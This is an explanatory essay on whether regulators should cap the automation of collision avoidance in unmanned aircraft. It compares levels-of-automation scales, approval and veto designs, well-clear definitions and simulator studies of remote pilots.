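# Whether to cap the automation of collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft, and when automating a pilot's judgment is acceptable

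## The task of avoiding other aircraft and the question of a maximum level of automation

An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board. A remote pilot is responsible for the flight and commands the aircraft over a radio link from a control station. Aviation has long relied on pilots looking out of the window to keep aircraft apart, which a remote pilot cannot do. Unmanned aircraft instead use "detect and avoid", the collective name for the sensors, software, displays and procedures that help them find and avoid other aircraft.

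Designers can divide the work of avoiding other aircraft between the remote pilot and the machine in many ways. In the least automated designs, the equipment only displays nearby traffic and the pilot does the rest. In the most automated, the aircraft detects the traffic, chooses a maneuver and flies it before the pilot has reacted. Regulators could forbid the most automated designs by setting a maximum level of automation. Whether they should depends on what a pilot's judgment adds at each stage of an encounter between two aircraft, and on whether a machine can add the same thing.

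### What a pilot on board does

The traditional method is called "see and avoid". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines it as a duty to observe other aircraft and maneuver to avoid them whenever the weather permits. SKYbrary's *See and Avoid* (2025), an entry in an online aviation safety encyclopedia, adds that the pilot should actively search for other aircraft, especially in airspace where some traffic is not under air traffic control.

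In the United States, the duty to avoid other aircraft rests mainly on three sections of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations: Section 91.3, Section 91.111, and *Right-of-way rules* (2012). Section 91.3 makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. It also lets the pilot break other flight rules in an emergency that requires immediate action, but only as far as the emergency requires. Section 91.111 forbids flying so close to another aircraft that it creates a collision hazard.

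Section 91.113 of the eCFR, *Right-of-way rules*, requires pilots to watch for other aircraft whenever the weather allows, even when they are flying on instruments under a controller's clearance. An aircraft in distress has priority over all others. When two aircraft of the same category converge at about the same altitude, the one on the other's right has priority. Pilots who meet head-on each turn right, and a pilot who overtakes another aircraft passes to the right of it. Balloons have priority over all other categories, gliders over powered aircraft, and aircraft on final approach over others in flight. A pilot who has to give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft "unless well clear". The section gives no distance for "well clear", and pilots have always judged it by eye.

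The eye is a modest instrument for this. Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, updated a model that J.W. Andrews developed at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in the 1980s and 1990s. The model treats sighting another aircraft as a random event whose rate at any moment is

λ = β · (A / r²) · exp(−2.996 r / R)

where A is the area that the other aircraft presents, r its distance, R the visibility, and β a number, fitted to flight tests, for how effectively the pilot searches. The exponential stands for haze: when the other aircraft is exactly as far off as the visibility, haze cuts the rate to a twentieth.

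The rate of sighting falls with the square of the distance, so most of the chance of seeing another aircraft comes late in the approach. Ignoring haze, the opportunity accumulated over a steady approach to distance r is proportional to the other aircraft's visible area, A, divided by the product of r and the closing speed. Doubling the closing speed therefore halves the opportunity. Head-on meetings are the worst case because they combine the highest closing speed with a small target. A Cessna 172, a common light aircraft, presents about 110 square feet from the front and 430 from directly above or below. Some traffic never comes into view, since Underhill and colleagues let their simulated pilot see only 15 degrees up and 17 degrees down. They also expect their results to overstate how well human pilots do, partly because earlier investigators had suspected that real crews search less attentively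 than the pilots in Andrews's flight tests.

The system depends on both pilots looking, because if one misses the other aircraft, the other pilot may still turn away. Underhill and colleagues call this "see and be seen", and they argue that detect and avoid should match the safety of the whole interaction between the two pilots.

### What goes missing when the pilot leaves the aircraft

Small unmanned aircraft weaken both halves of that arrangement, because they have nobody on board to look out and are themselves hard to spot. At a January 2018 workshop, Kim Cardosi of the Volpe Center, a US transportation research center, said that pilots of crewed aircraft cannot reliably be expected to see and avoid small drones. Her remarks are recorded in the National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* (2018), where UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system.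 Mica Endsley, a specialist in situation awareness, said at the same workshop that the cameras on unmanned aircraft have a narrow view and often do not face the direction of flight.

A traffic display restores only some of the information that a remote pilot loses by not being in the cockpit. Erik Theunissen of the Netherlands Defense Academy described a pilot who looks out at a large drone and a crewed twin-engine King Air and knows which one has people in it. On a display, the same pilot sees two symbols and cannot see the wings move, which makes it harder to anticipate a turn. Theunissen argued in the National Academies' *Near-Term Human-Systems Integration Challenges with UAS Automation* (2018) that designers would need a good reason to take such knowledge away. *UAS Human Factors Control Station Design Standards* (Pankok, Bass and colleagues, 2017) adds that remote pilots also lose sound,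 motion and peripheral vision, and that delay on the radio link makes trouble harder to recognize.

The Flight Safety Foundation quotes an FAA definition of the substitute under its older name, sense and avoid. The definition requires the aircraft to remain well clear of other traffic and to avoid collisions with it. The difference between these two requirements becomes clear during an encounter.

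### One encounter, from detection to the return to course

Suppose a large unmanned aircraft is cruising under an air traffic controller's clearance, and a light aircraft whose pilot is not in radio contact with anyone approaches from the right at about the same height.

The unmanned aircraft first has to detect the light aircraft. Its equipment may pick up a transponder reply or a broadcast position. If the light aircraft transmits neither, only a radar, a camera or a similar sensor can detect it. Software then tracks the light aircraft by combining successive detections into an estimate of its position, speed and direction. Any error in the estimate grows as the software projects the two aircraft's paths forward.

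The next step is to judge whether the light aircraft is a threat. While there is time, the aim is to remain "well clear", or far enough away that nobody needs an emergency maneuver. Here the light aircraft is on the right and has priority, so the unmanned aircraft should give way early, usually with a gentle turn that the remote pilot can first discuss with the controller. Underhill and colleagues conclude from the right-of-way rule that if an imminent hazard forces an avoidance maneuver, the aircraft that should have yielded has already failed to do so.

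Collision avoidance is a maneuver made in the last seconds after that failure to keep the aircraft from hitting each other. Analysts usually measure its success by counting near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, because actual collisions are too rare to be a convenient measure.

A person or an automated system must now choose the maneuver. Airliners have long carried TCAS II, a system that issues resolution advisories, which are instructions to maneuver, or not to maneuver, in a stated way, such as "climb" or "do not descend". A newer family of systems, ACAS X, includes ACAS Xu for large unmanned aircraft and ACAS sXu for small ones.

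Then the aircraft has to fly the maneuver. Scheff (2018) reviewed more than 100 regulatory and guidance documents for NASA in *Automated Collision Avoidance (ACA) and Automated Return to Course (ARTC)* and split the automatic version of this step into functions. When the resolution advisory arrives, the system alerts the remote pilot, leaves time for the pilot to intervene "if appropriate", sends commands to the flight controls, shows the pilot the maneuver's progress and signals when it is complete. Much of the later dispute is over the words "if appropriate". One FAA circular in Scheff's tables puts the warning at 25 seconds before the closest approach. Where the pilot may intervene, European guidance in the same tables requires enough warning time for the pilot to notice the alert, work out a response and start it, and for signals to travel both ways over the radio link.

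After a "clear of conflict" signal, the aircraft ends the encounter by returning to its original route or to whatever route the controller has assigned since. Turning back can bring it into the path of another aircraft. Scheff found no source for how a system should work out the return maneuver, and reported that very few manufacturers were building the function.

### The judgments at stake

Four decisions in that sequence have traditionally belonged to a pilot.

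The pilot decides whether the traffic is a threat. A computer can easily project another aircraft's path in a straight line, but guessing that a light aircraft near an airfield is about to turn toward the runway takes knowledge of what pilots do there. Missing a real threat can lead to a collision, and a needless maneuver can start a new conflict.

The pilot decides who has the right of way, and the rule for doing so depends on facts that a radar track may not include. A pilot who is close enough can see that another aircraft is in distress, is a glider or has a tow line. Section 91.113, as it stood in July 2026, also had no provision for unmanned aircraft. Researchers were still drafting one in August 2024, when a group of universities sent the FAA ASSURE's *Propose UAS Right-of-Way Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2024).

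The pilot also decides which way to turn. The rule specifies the turn for aircraft meeting head-on or "nearly" head-on, but the pilot must judge what counts as "nearly". Terrain, cloud or a third aircraft can also make the standard turn a bad choice.

Last, the pilot decides when to depart from an air traffic control clearance. Under section 91.123, a pilot may do so without an amended clearance only in an emergency or in response to a resolution advisory. A maneuver to remain well clear normally falls under neither exception, so the remote pilot has to talk to the controller first. An aircraft that turns automatically at this stage could surprise the controller, who is responsible for separating it from other aircraft.

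These decisions differ in how well they suit a machine. In a talk reported in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Mary Cummings, then at Duke University, ordered tasks from skills through rules and knowledge to expertise. She argued that automation gets harder along that order and is hardest where a task needs expertise under high uncertainty. Flying a commanded climb is at the easy end, while reading another pilot's intentions is much further along. An argument for or against automating all of collision avoidance will therefore be wrong about some part of it.

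### Three kinds of rule

A maximum level, or cap, forbids automation above a stated step on some scale. A cap on automated collision avoidance might let software recommend a turn but require the remote pilot to command it. A minimum level requires at least a stated amount of automation, such as enough for every aircraft to fly itself safely after the radio link fails. Both rules specify how a task must be done rather than the result it must achieve.

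A performance target specifies the result and leaves open whether a person or a machine achieves it. The usual measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with a collision avoidance system divided by the probability without it, over the same encounters. If 100 of 1,000 simulated encounters end in a near mid-air collision without the system and 20 do with it, the ratio is 0.2. The *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements*, from the standards body ASTM, sets this kind of target for aircraft no larger than 25 feet and slower than 100 knots, in airspace with few crewed aircraft.

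Regulators can combine these rules, but some combinations conflict. If the link delay and the pilot's reaction together use up the warning time, a cap that requires the pilot's command makes a strict target impossible to meet. By contrast, poor software can satisfy a minimum level of automation as fully as good software can. Targets avoid both problems, but proving that a system meets one requires someone to choose the encounters and model the pilots. Underhill and colleagues insist that a target should not rest solely on how often aircraft are likely to meet, because the duty to give way still applies in empty airspace.

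### Where the question came from

The 2018 workshop is the natural place to look for the question's origin. About 75 people attended the two-day event in Washington (National Academies, *Introduction*, 2018), which NASA funded. *Human-Automation Interaction Considerations for Unmanned Aerial System Integration* (Haller, 2018) presents the statements as the participants' own, without the Academies' endorsement.

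The National Academies' *The Reality of Full Ground-Control Automation* (2018) describes a panel that gave differing answers on "what can be automated, what should be automated, and what should not be automated". Marcie Langelier of the US Navy called collision avoidance an obvious case for automation. On the Navy's Triton, a large surveillance drone, the function had to be on board and automatic because of closing speeds and link delays, although she also wanted pilots or controllers to be able to override its decisions. Rob Hughes of Northrop Grumman doubted that more autonomy always brings more safety, and asked what automation should not accomplish, but did not give a list.

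Another session addressed the minimum automation that unmanned aircraft need in shared airspace. Ellen Bass of Drexel University recalled a heated argument over whether every aircraft must be able to land itself. Some pilots took pride in being able to land perfectly well themselves. Bass replied that an aircraft could meet a gust of wind and lose its link in the last 50 feet, so the minimum should be based on the worst conditions.

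Nobody at these sessions explicitly asked whether automation should have a maximum level. The panel in the National Academies' *Knowledge Gaps* (2018) had to identify what researchers did not yet understand about pilots and control-station automation. Several participants in the National Academies' *Final Thoughts* (2018) came closest, raising how much automation is enough and when it might do more harm than good. They had no firm answer, and several noted that the workshop had not analyzed the matter. These are also questions about design. A cap is a legal rule, and a regulator could want one for other reasons, such as keeping a responsible person in charge.

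In A7, a study for the FAA, Pankok and colleagues also looked for a minimum level of automation. They concluded that remote pilots with suitable alerts could safely do the basic flying tasks from climb to approach without control automation, except that the aircraft needs an autonomous mode in case the link is lost. They excluded automation for sensing and avoiding traffic, and left detect and avoid to future work. The question of a maximum level for collision avoidance therefore does not come from any of these sources, including the workshop and A7.

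A7 does contain something very like a cap, though, among the planning assumptions it took from the FAA's 2013 roadmap for unmanned aircraft. The assumption reads "No fully autonomous operations permitted", and gives the remote pilot full control or the authority to override at all times "during normal UAS operations". The word "normal" allows for the lost-link mode, but it is unclear whether it also allows an automatic maneuver when the link is working and another aircraft is 25 seconds away.

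## How levels of automation are defined and what a maximum would restrict

The 2013 planning assumption "No fully autonomous operations permitted" is hard to apply partly because "fully autonomous" is not tied to a particular scale of automation. A cap could refer to any of several scales, which divide the work between pilot and machine differently, so the same number, or even the same phrase, can forbid different aircraft depending on the scale.

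### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale comes from research on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, ranked ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. In the version that later researchers usually cite, the levels are:

1. The computer gives no help, and the human decides and does everything.
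2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the human.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the human only if its program calls for it.
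10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the human.

The list mixes several criteria. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how much advice the human gets, and levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the human does nothing. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the human learns afterward, so setting the cap at level 7 instead of level 8 would be a rule about reporting. The list also has no level for a machine that acts immediately but lets the human stop it partway through, a common design for automatic avoidance maneuvers.

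All ten levels describe deciding and acting, but a detect-and-avoid system also has to find the other aircraft and work out where it is going. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) includes this earlier work by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding and acting. Each stage can have its own level. A radar that finds a light aircraft automates the first stage, and software that projects its path automates the second, but neither commits the unmanned aircraft to a maneuver. Parasuraman and his co-authors thought automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so they wanted an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far.

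### Authority and autonomy

Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, arranged the levels of automation as seven "management modes". In *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*, two military officers, Olson and Wuennenberg, worked out what each mode would mean for collision avoidance in an unmanned aircraft.

In direct manual control and assisted manual control, the pilot flies the avoidance maneuver much as in an ordinary aircraft. In shared control, the automation reshapes the pilot's inputs, so the pilot also needs to know how it will alter an avoidance command. Under management by delegation, the pilot can hand the task to the automation. The display has to show whether the automation has the task and warn the pilot when it cannot perform it. Under management by consent, the aircraft requests the pilot's permission before it maneuvers.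 Under management by exception, it maneuvers without permission and the pilot can intervene afterward. In autonomous operation, the pilot cannot override the automation. Olson and Wuennenberg were unsure what information, if any, a display should provide at this level.

They also distinguish two properties that people often confuse: autonomy, the ability to act without human input, and authority, the ability to make control inputs that the human cannot override. Both generally increase from the manual end of Billings's scale to the automatic end, but a designer can vary them independently. An aircraft that starts climbing by itself and levels off when the pilot presses a button has a lot of autonomy and little authority. An aircraft that waits for approval and then locks the pilot out until the climb is over has little autonomy but complete authority during the climb.

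A rule maker who wants to keep a human in charge has to choose whether to limit the automation's authority or its autonomy. The override clause in the 2013 assumption limits authority. On that reading, an automatic maneuver complies as long as the pilot can stop it. Requiring the pilot's approval limits autonomy instead.

A cap that required manual flying would be hard to apply to aircraft that offer only limited manual control. Olson and Wuennenberg give the example of Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. They argue that if the pilot of such an aircraft cannot change its rate of climb to avoid a collision, the aircraft may need an automated system that can detect the danger and intervene.

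### The JARUS levels

Regulators from many countries work together on unmanned aircraft in a group called JARUS, the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems. Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues (2023), in *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations*, wrote its method for assessing automation one function at a time. EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation* summarizes the six levels:

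- Level 0, manual operation: the human does everything.
- Level 1, assisted operation: the machine supplies information or similar help.
- Level 2, task reduction: the machine does part of the work, but the human leads.
- Level 3, supervised automation: the machine performs the function while the human watches continuously and can intervene.
- Level 4, manage by exception: the machine performs the function and alerts the human only when there is a problem. The human need not watch but must be available.
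- Level 5, full automation: the human does not monitor the function and normally cannot intervene in real time.

Speed control illustrates the middle of the scale. At level 2 the pilot commands an airspeed and the machine works the throttle. At level 3 the machine sets the airspeed under the pilot's supervision. At level 4 the machine alerts the pilot only if the speed goes outside preset limits.

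The method also uses three terms that appear in most debates about automation. A human "in the loop" gives the inputs and evaluates the results. A human "on the loop" monitors a machine that does both, and a human "off the loop" neither performs these tasks nor monitors the machine. The pilot is in the loop at levels 0 to 2, on the loop at level 3 and off the loop at level 5. Level 4 doesn't fit any of the terms neatly because the pilot is on call but not watching.

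Billings and JARUS use "exception" differently. Under Billings's management by exception, the pilot has to recognize what the aircraft is doing, and why, in order to object. Olson and Wuennenberg thought this might demand more of the pilot than giving consent does. Under JARUS level 4, the pilot can look away until an alert sounds. A rule that allowed automation "up to management by exception" would therefore require the pilot to keep watching under Billings's definition but not under JARUS's.

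### Scoring one system

Suppose the large unmanned aircraft has an ordinary detect-and-avoid system when it encounters the light aircraft approaching from its right. While there is time to remain well clear, the display shows which headings would keep the two aircraft apart. The pilot picks one, talks to the controller and enters the heading into the autopilot. If that fails and a collision threatens, the software selects a climb or descent, alerts the pilot and flies the maneuver unless the pilot stops it.

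The JARUS levels can be applied to each of the four stages, although some of the scores are open to argument:

| Stage | Remaining well clear | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 4: sensors and software find and track the traffic, and alert the pilot if they fail | 4: the same |
| Analyzing it | 2: software projects the paths, and the pilot judges what the light aircraft is likely to do | 4: software alone determines that a collision threatens |
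| Deciding | 1: the display shows safe headings, and the pilot chooses | 3: software selects the maneuver, and the pilot can reject it |
| Acting | 2: the pilot enters a heading, and the autopilot flies it | 3: the aircraft flies the maneuver, and the pilot can stop it |

This system's scores range from 1 to 4, so no single number describes it. The average, 2.9, means very little because nobody has shown that the step from level 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from level 3 to 4.

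Suppose a regulator sets a maximum of level 3 for "the detect-and-avoid system". If the highest score counts, the system is illegal, and the easiest remedy is to make the pilot supervise the radar continuously, which would waste the pilot's attention. If only the decision counts, the system is legal. A maximum of level 2 on the decision alone would allow everything the system does to remain well clear but forbid its automatic maneuver in the last seconds. The same maximum applied to every stage would also forbid the tracking software.

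JARUS's own *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024) raises the same difficulty. It proposes grouping the levels to decide which aircraft may use which airspace. The "legacy" group covers aircraft whose functions for fitting into the airspace, such as remaining well clear, are at levels 0 to 2. Levels 3 and 4 form a "machine-aided" group, and level 5 an "automated" one. The example system belongs in the legacy group if remaining well clear counts as one function and the pilot's decision sets its level. It belongs in the machine-aided group if detecting traffic counts as a separate function. The white paper leaves open whether a level 3 aircraft could enter legacy airspace or would have to "downgrade" first. If it had to downgrade, the airspace class would act as a local cap on automation.

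### Approval and veto

On the ten-level scale, a level 5 aircraft maneuvers only if the pilot approves, and a level 6 aircraft maneuvers unless the pilot vetoes. Capping automation at either level keeps a human involved in every maneuver, but if the pilot does not respond, a level 5 aircraft flies straight on while a level 6 aircraft maneuvers.

"Veto" is ambiguous. At level 6 the pilot can object before the aircraft moves, whereas in Billings's management by exception the pilot can object after it moves. The table compares five designs under three possible caps.

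| What the aircraft does | Cap: only with the pilot's approval | Cap: only after the pilot has had time to veto | Cap: only if the pilot can stop the maneuver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a maneuver for the pilot to fly | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Waits for approval, then flies the maneuver | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Announces the maneuver, waits a few seconds, then flies it unless the pilot objects | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
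| Flies the maneuver at once, but the pilot can stop it | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Flies the maneuver at once, and the pilot cannot stop it | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

(The second and third rows assume that the pilot can also stop the maneuver once it has begun.)

Invented but plausible timings show why the choice matters. Suppose the alert comes 25 seconds before the closest approach, a signal takes one second each way over the radio link, and the pilot needs eight seconds to assess the situation and respond. Approval then reaches the aircraft ten seconds after the alert, which leaves 15 seconds for the maneuver, but if the pilot misses the alert, the aircraft does not maneuver at all.

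If the aircraft instead waits five seconds for a veto, it starts maneuvering with 20 seconds left, whether or not the pilot has noticed anything. But this pilot's veto would also take ten seconds to arrive, five seconds after the maneuver began, so the pilot could only stop the maneuver, not prevent it. A longer veto period would let the pilot object beforehand, but it would give up the time that the automatic maneuver was meant to save. A regulator who caps automation at level 6 therefore also has to specify the length of the veto period for the cap to have much effect.

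### Whether levels are a sound basis for rules

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the Department of Defense abandon "levels of autonomy" altogether. Its task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and found them unhelpful to designers and even counter-productive, because they drew attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. The task force also argued that a system can be at several levels at once, since some functions need a human in the loop while others run without one, whereas levels suggest that a vehicle can operate at one level for a whole mission. It said that treating levels as a development plan had led to designs that provided specific functions but not overall resilience.

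The scoring example supports the point that an aircraft can operate at several levels at once, and I don't see how a single number could describe the whole aircraft. The argument is weaker against a rule about one function in one phase of an encounter. The Defense Science Board was also advising people who design and buy military systems, not people who write safety rules, and the department had asked it for ways to use autonomy more aggressively. Under the framework it proposed instead, designers state which functions belong to the human and which to the computer, and the division can change from one phase of a mission to the next. A regulator could write a narrow cap in the same terms.

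Aviation bodies have moved in the same direction but still use levels. *Autonomy and Automation*, a working paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization's panel on remotely piloted aircraft, recommended describing automation by the specific system and task, but also proposed developing a set of levels. JARUS warns that levels can oversimplify, since designers automate functions rather than whole systems. It adds that some functions, such as responsibility for an operation's safety, may never become fully autonomous.

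A newer proposal would go further and replace rigid levels with a description of the relationship between human operators and autonomous agents. Commercial UAV News reported in 2026 on the proposal, a draft ASTM standard presented the year before at a meeting of a NASA-sponsored working group. This approach might well describe a design better, but regulators would still have to decide whether to cap automation. For example, a rule requiring the operator to approve what the agent proposes would forbid the same aircraft as a cap at level 5.

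Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with another human factors researcher that models of types and levels of automation based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. If so, a regulator can use a level to describe what a machine does but should not infer from it how well the pilot will perform.

Regulators have a practical reason to keep levels, or something like them, because a rule has to specify something an inspector can check. At the 2018 workshop, Ellen Bass and Erik Theunissen listed what is needed before setting a minimum level. According to the National Academies' record, the list included a classification fine enough to distinguish the possible levels, a breakdown of the system into parts small enough for each to have a single classification, performance requirements, and an organized overview of the options. Setting a maximum would require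 the same classification and breakdown.

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) classifies each task by three checkable criteria, namely whether the automation can perform it, whether the pilot must monitor it and whether the pilot can also perform it. "Assistive" automation only helps the pilot. "Supervised" automation can do the task while the pilot monitors it, and "alternative" automation can do it without monitoring, although perhaps not in all conditions. With "autonomous" automation, the pilot has no means of doing the task. The FAA uses these categories to help set reliability requirements and pilot qualifications, and does not propose a cap. The categories would be awkward to use as a cap on collision avoidance, because a design that waits for the pilot's approval and a design that lets the pilot veto its action both seem to count as supervised.

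An inspector could still tell those two designs apart by feeding the system a simulated intruder, leaving the pilot's controls alone and checking whether the aircraft turns. A second run with the override pressed would show whether the pilot can stop the maneuver and how quickly. Both tests concern one function in one phase, and neither requires anyone to agree on what "autonomous" means.

An inspector can confirm that the aircraft waits for the pilot to press a button, but the quality of the pilot's decision is much harder to inspect. Olson and Wuennenberg write that a design requiring the pilot's approval needs what Billings calls "informed consent", meaning that the pilot has enough information and time to judge whether the proposed maneuver is suitable. They cite research suggesting that this is difficult to provide under time pressure. Experiments with pilots are needed to find out whether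 they judge the maneuver at all in the seconds available before they press the button.

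## Staying well clear: what the remote pilot decides

When a conflict appears a minute or more ahead, the remote pilot has time to work out who has priority, talk to the controller and choose among several turns, rather than only approve or reject a maneuver. If a pilot's judgment adds anything to detect and avoid, it is most likely to do so in these conflicts.

### How close is too close

Pilots judge "well clear" by eye, but software needs numbers. Shively, Hobbs and colleagues (2015), in *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)*, gave the International Civil Aviation Organization the definition that US standards writers had settled on for large unmanned aircraft. Two aircraft are no longer well clear when all of the following hold:

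- The time to their closest approach, on a measure called modified tau, is 35 seconds or less.
- If both continue straight, they will pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
- Their heights differ by 450 feet or less.

The paper lists these limits as conditions for being well clear. That must be a slip, because two aircraft that met all of them would be in conflict.

The time limit needs some explanation. Distance divided by closing speed is a poor measure of danger when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a closing speed of 10 knots, an aircraft 35 seconds away is only about 590 feet behind. Modified tau, which comes from TCAS, corrects for this with a fixed distance D, here 4,000 feet:

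τ = (r² − D²) / (r · c)

where r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft and c is their closing speed. Inside 4,000 feet, the time counts as zero. At 10 knots the formula reaches 35 seconds when the aircraft are about 4,300 feet apart. At 300 knots it does so at about 18,600 feet, or three nautical miles, so the protected volume grows with the closing speed.

Shively and colleagues explain that the well-clear zone should be large enough to keep the other aircraft's collision avoidance system from ordering a maneuver, to limit the traffic alerts that controllers issue and to avoid alarming other pilots, but small enough that unmanned aircraft do not disrupt traffic with long detours. The FAA adjusted a research panel's original proposal because visual and instrument traffic can be 500 feet apart. With a limit of 450 feet, aircraft at that ordinary spacing do not count as a conflict.

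RTCA, a US organization that writes standards for aviation equipment, used this definition in DO-365, its standard for detect and avoid. A later version has different limits for aircraft without transponders and smaller limits near airports, according to Bleakley and Sunil's *Testing Operating Procedures for Large UAS with Detect and Avoid Capabilities*.

For unmanned aircraft no larger than 25 feet, the 2023 edition of ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* sets a simpler boundary of 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically, with no time limit. (ASTM issued a new edition in 2025.) Even this boundary is four times as wide and two and a half times as tall as the one for a near mid-air collision. The standard assumes that no controller is separating the unmanned aircraft from other traffic, so the remote pilot usually has nobody to negotiate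 with.

### From the alert to the turn

In the earlier example, a light aircraft converges on the large unmanned aircraft from its right. In the system that Bleakley and Sunil tested, the pilot gets a yellow "corrective" alert if the software projects a loss of well clear within 75 seconds, and a voice announces "traffic, avoid". If the projected loss is within 55 seconds, the alert becomes a red "warning" and the voice announces "traffic, maneuver now". A milder "preventive" alert covers traffic that will pass close by but just outside the vertical limit.

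After a yellow corrective alert, the pilot should agree on a maneuver with the controller before flying it. A red warning means there is no time for that, so the pilot should turn first and radio the controller afterward.

The display then helps the pilot choose a maneuver. Shively and colleagues distinguish three kinds of guidance. An informational display shows only the traffic and the alerts, a suggestive one shows a range of possible solutions, and a directive one gives a single maneuver to fly. Resolution advisories are directive, but the standard guidance for remaining well clear is suggestive. Colored bands on the compass ring and altitude scale mark the headings and altitudes that lead to a conflict. The pilot chooses from the remaining options and should apply the right-of-way rules.

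In this encounter the bands might cover the current heading and some headings on either side. A small left turn and a larger right turn would both keep the aircraft apart, but only the right turn takes the unmanned aircraft behind the light aircraft, which has priority. The pilot chooses a turn, gets the controller's approval, enters the new heading and watches for a safe moment to return to course.

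### Whether there is time to call

To decide whether to call the controller or turn at once, a pilot has to estimate how much time is left, and pilots in a NASA experiment did this badly without help. For *Utility of Visual and Auditory Warning Alerting for Traffic Avoidance* (2018), Monk, Fern and colleagues divided 15 experienced pilots into three groups. Each pilot flew a simulated MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone, through four 45-minute scenarios, each with 15 encounters. Every encounter would end in a loss of well clear if the pilot did nothing.

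One group saw only the yellow caution. A second also heard a spoken warning when less than 25 seconds remained before the loss of well clear, and the third heard the warning and saw the symbol turn red. (Bleakley and Sunil's system allowed 55 seconds.) The groups differed mainly in the urgent encounters, where the first alert came 15 or 25 seconds before the loss of well clear.

| Display | Pilot called the controller before maneuvering | Average time from alert to first command sent | Loss of well clear |
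|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow caution only | 76% | 12.6 seconds | 47.1% |
| Caution and spoken warning | 42% | 8.9 seconds | 40.8% |
| Caution, spoken warning and red symbol | 12% | 8.1 seconds | 15.5% |

The pilots with only a caution had to judge for themselves whether there was time to call the controller before turning. Monk and colleagues held them responsible for 43 losses of well clear, 39 of which happened because they talked to the controller first. Pilots with the full warning were the least likely to call when they should have turned. They were also the most likely to call when they did have time, doing so in 94% of those cases.

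The size of these effects is uncertain. Two pilots accounted for most of the poor maneuvers in the group with only the spoken warning, each in a single bad session. They kept choosing to climb or descend, although the simulated Reaper could do so at only 1,000 feet a minute. At that rate, a 450-foot change in altitude takes 27 seconds, longer than the urgent encounters allowed. The statistical tests also treated some 300 encounters as independent, although only 15 people flew them, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

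Still, the experiment supports automating the judgment of how much time remains, because pilots did better when the display showed them the time calculated by software. The experiment does not support automating the maneuver, since none of the groups had an aircraft that maneuvered by itself. Pilots who chose their own maneuvers nearly always stayed well clear when the first alert came at least 35 seconds before they would have lost well clear. There was only one such loss per display, although each pilot's scenarios included 36 encounters with that much warning.

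Another simulation, reported in the FAA's *Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports*, found that suggestive guidance worked as well under full-mission conditions and the alerts did not need to come earlier. *Human Factors Contributions to the Development of Standards for Displays* (Vu, Rorie and colleagues, 2020) reviews how simulations with pilots shaped the display requirements. It is a useful history of the standard but not an independent check on it, because two of its four authors, Rorie and Fern, also worked on the NASA warning experiment.

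### Right of way and the other pilot's intentions

Time is relatively easy to calculate, but right of way is harder because it depends on what the other pilot should do and whether they are doing it.

Bleakley and Sunil give several examples from trials at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR). General Atomics, which makes the large drone they simulated, paid for the work. One military remote pilot and three retired controllers worked through ten scenarios in simulated airspace around Rotterdam, while other pilots flew the surrounding traffic and made deliberate mistakes. In most scenarios the remote pilot knew the planned conflict in advance, but the controllers did not. Because only one remote pilot took part, the trials can reveal problems with a procedure but not how often they would occur.

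In one scenario the drone surveyed the port at 2,000 feet in uncontrolled airspace while two light aircraft without working transponders wandered through the area. The pilot relied mostly on the right-of-way rules, but sometimes the other aircraft broke them and he had to do something else. At one point an aircraft was descending behind the drone. The rules required that aircraft to give way and the drone to hold its course, but the voice alert was "traffic, maneuver now". The software had correctly detected that the two aircraft were too close, but the alert didn't account for which one had to move. Even with the pilot using his judgment, the drone sometimes lost well clear because the light aircraft kept turning, and he rated his workload as very high.

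A fixed procedure did worse in another scenario. The drone was on final approach when a helicopter turned in too early and ended up close behind and above it. The procedure for a warning near an airport was to abandon the landing and climb, so the pilot did, which brought the drone closer to the helicopter. Turning left would have been easier and safer. Bleakley and Sunil conclude that the procedure should not prescribe one response for every conflict near an airport.

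This is evidence against a crude rule, whether a pilot or a computer follows it. Better software could compare a climb with a left turn, because that comparison is geometric. It would have more trouble with the expectations that pilots and controllers share. Here, the helicopter was overtaking and so had to give way, and the tower controller would have told it to go around if there had been time.

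Sometimes a pilot seems to be using judgment when he only has information that the software lacks. During a survey flight beside an airway, the drone's track pointed toward a line of airliners and set off a corrective alert. The pilot did nothing because he could see that the next planned turn would come before any loss of well clear, and the alert ended about 20 seconds later. The software had projected the drone's path straight ahead because it did not use the flight plan, which a designer could supply.

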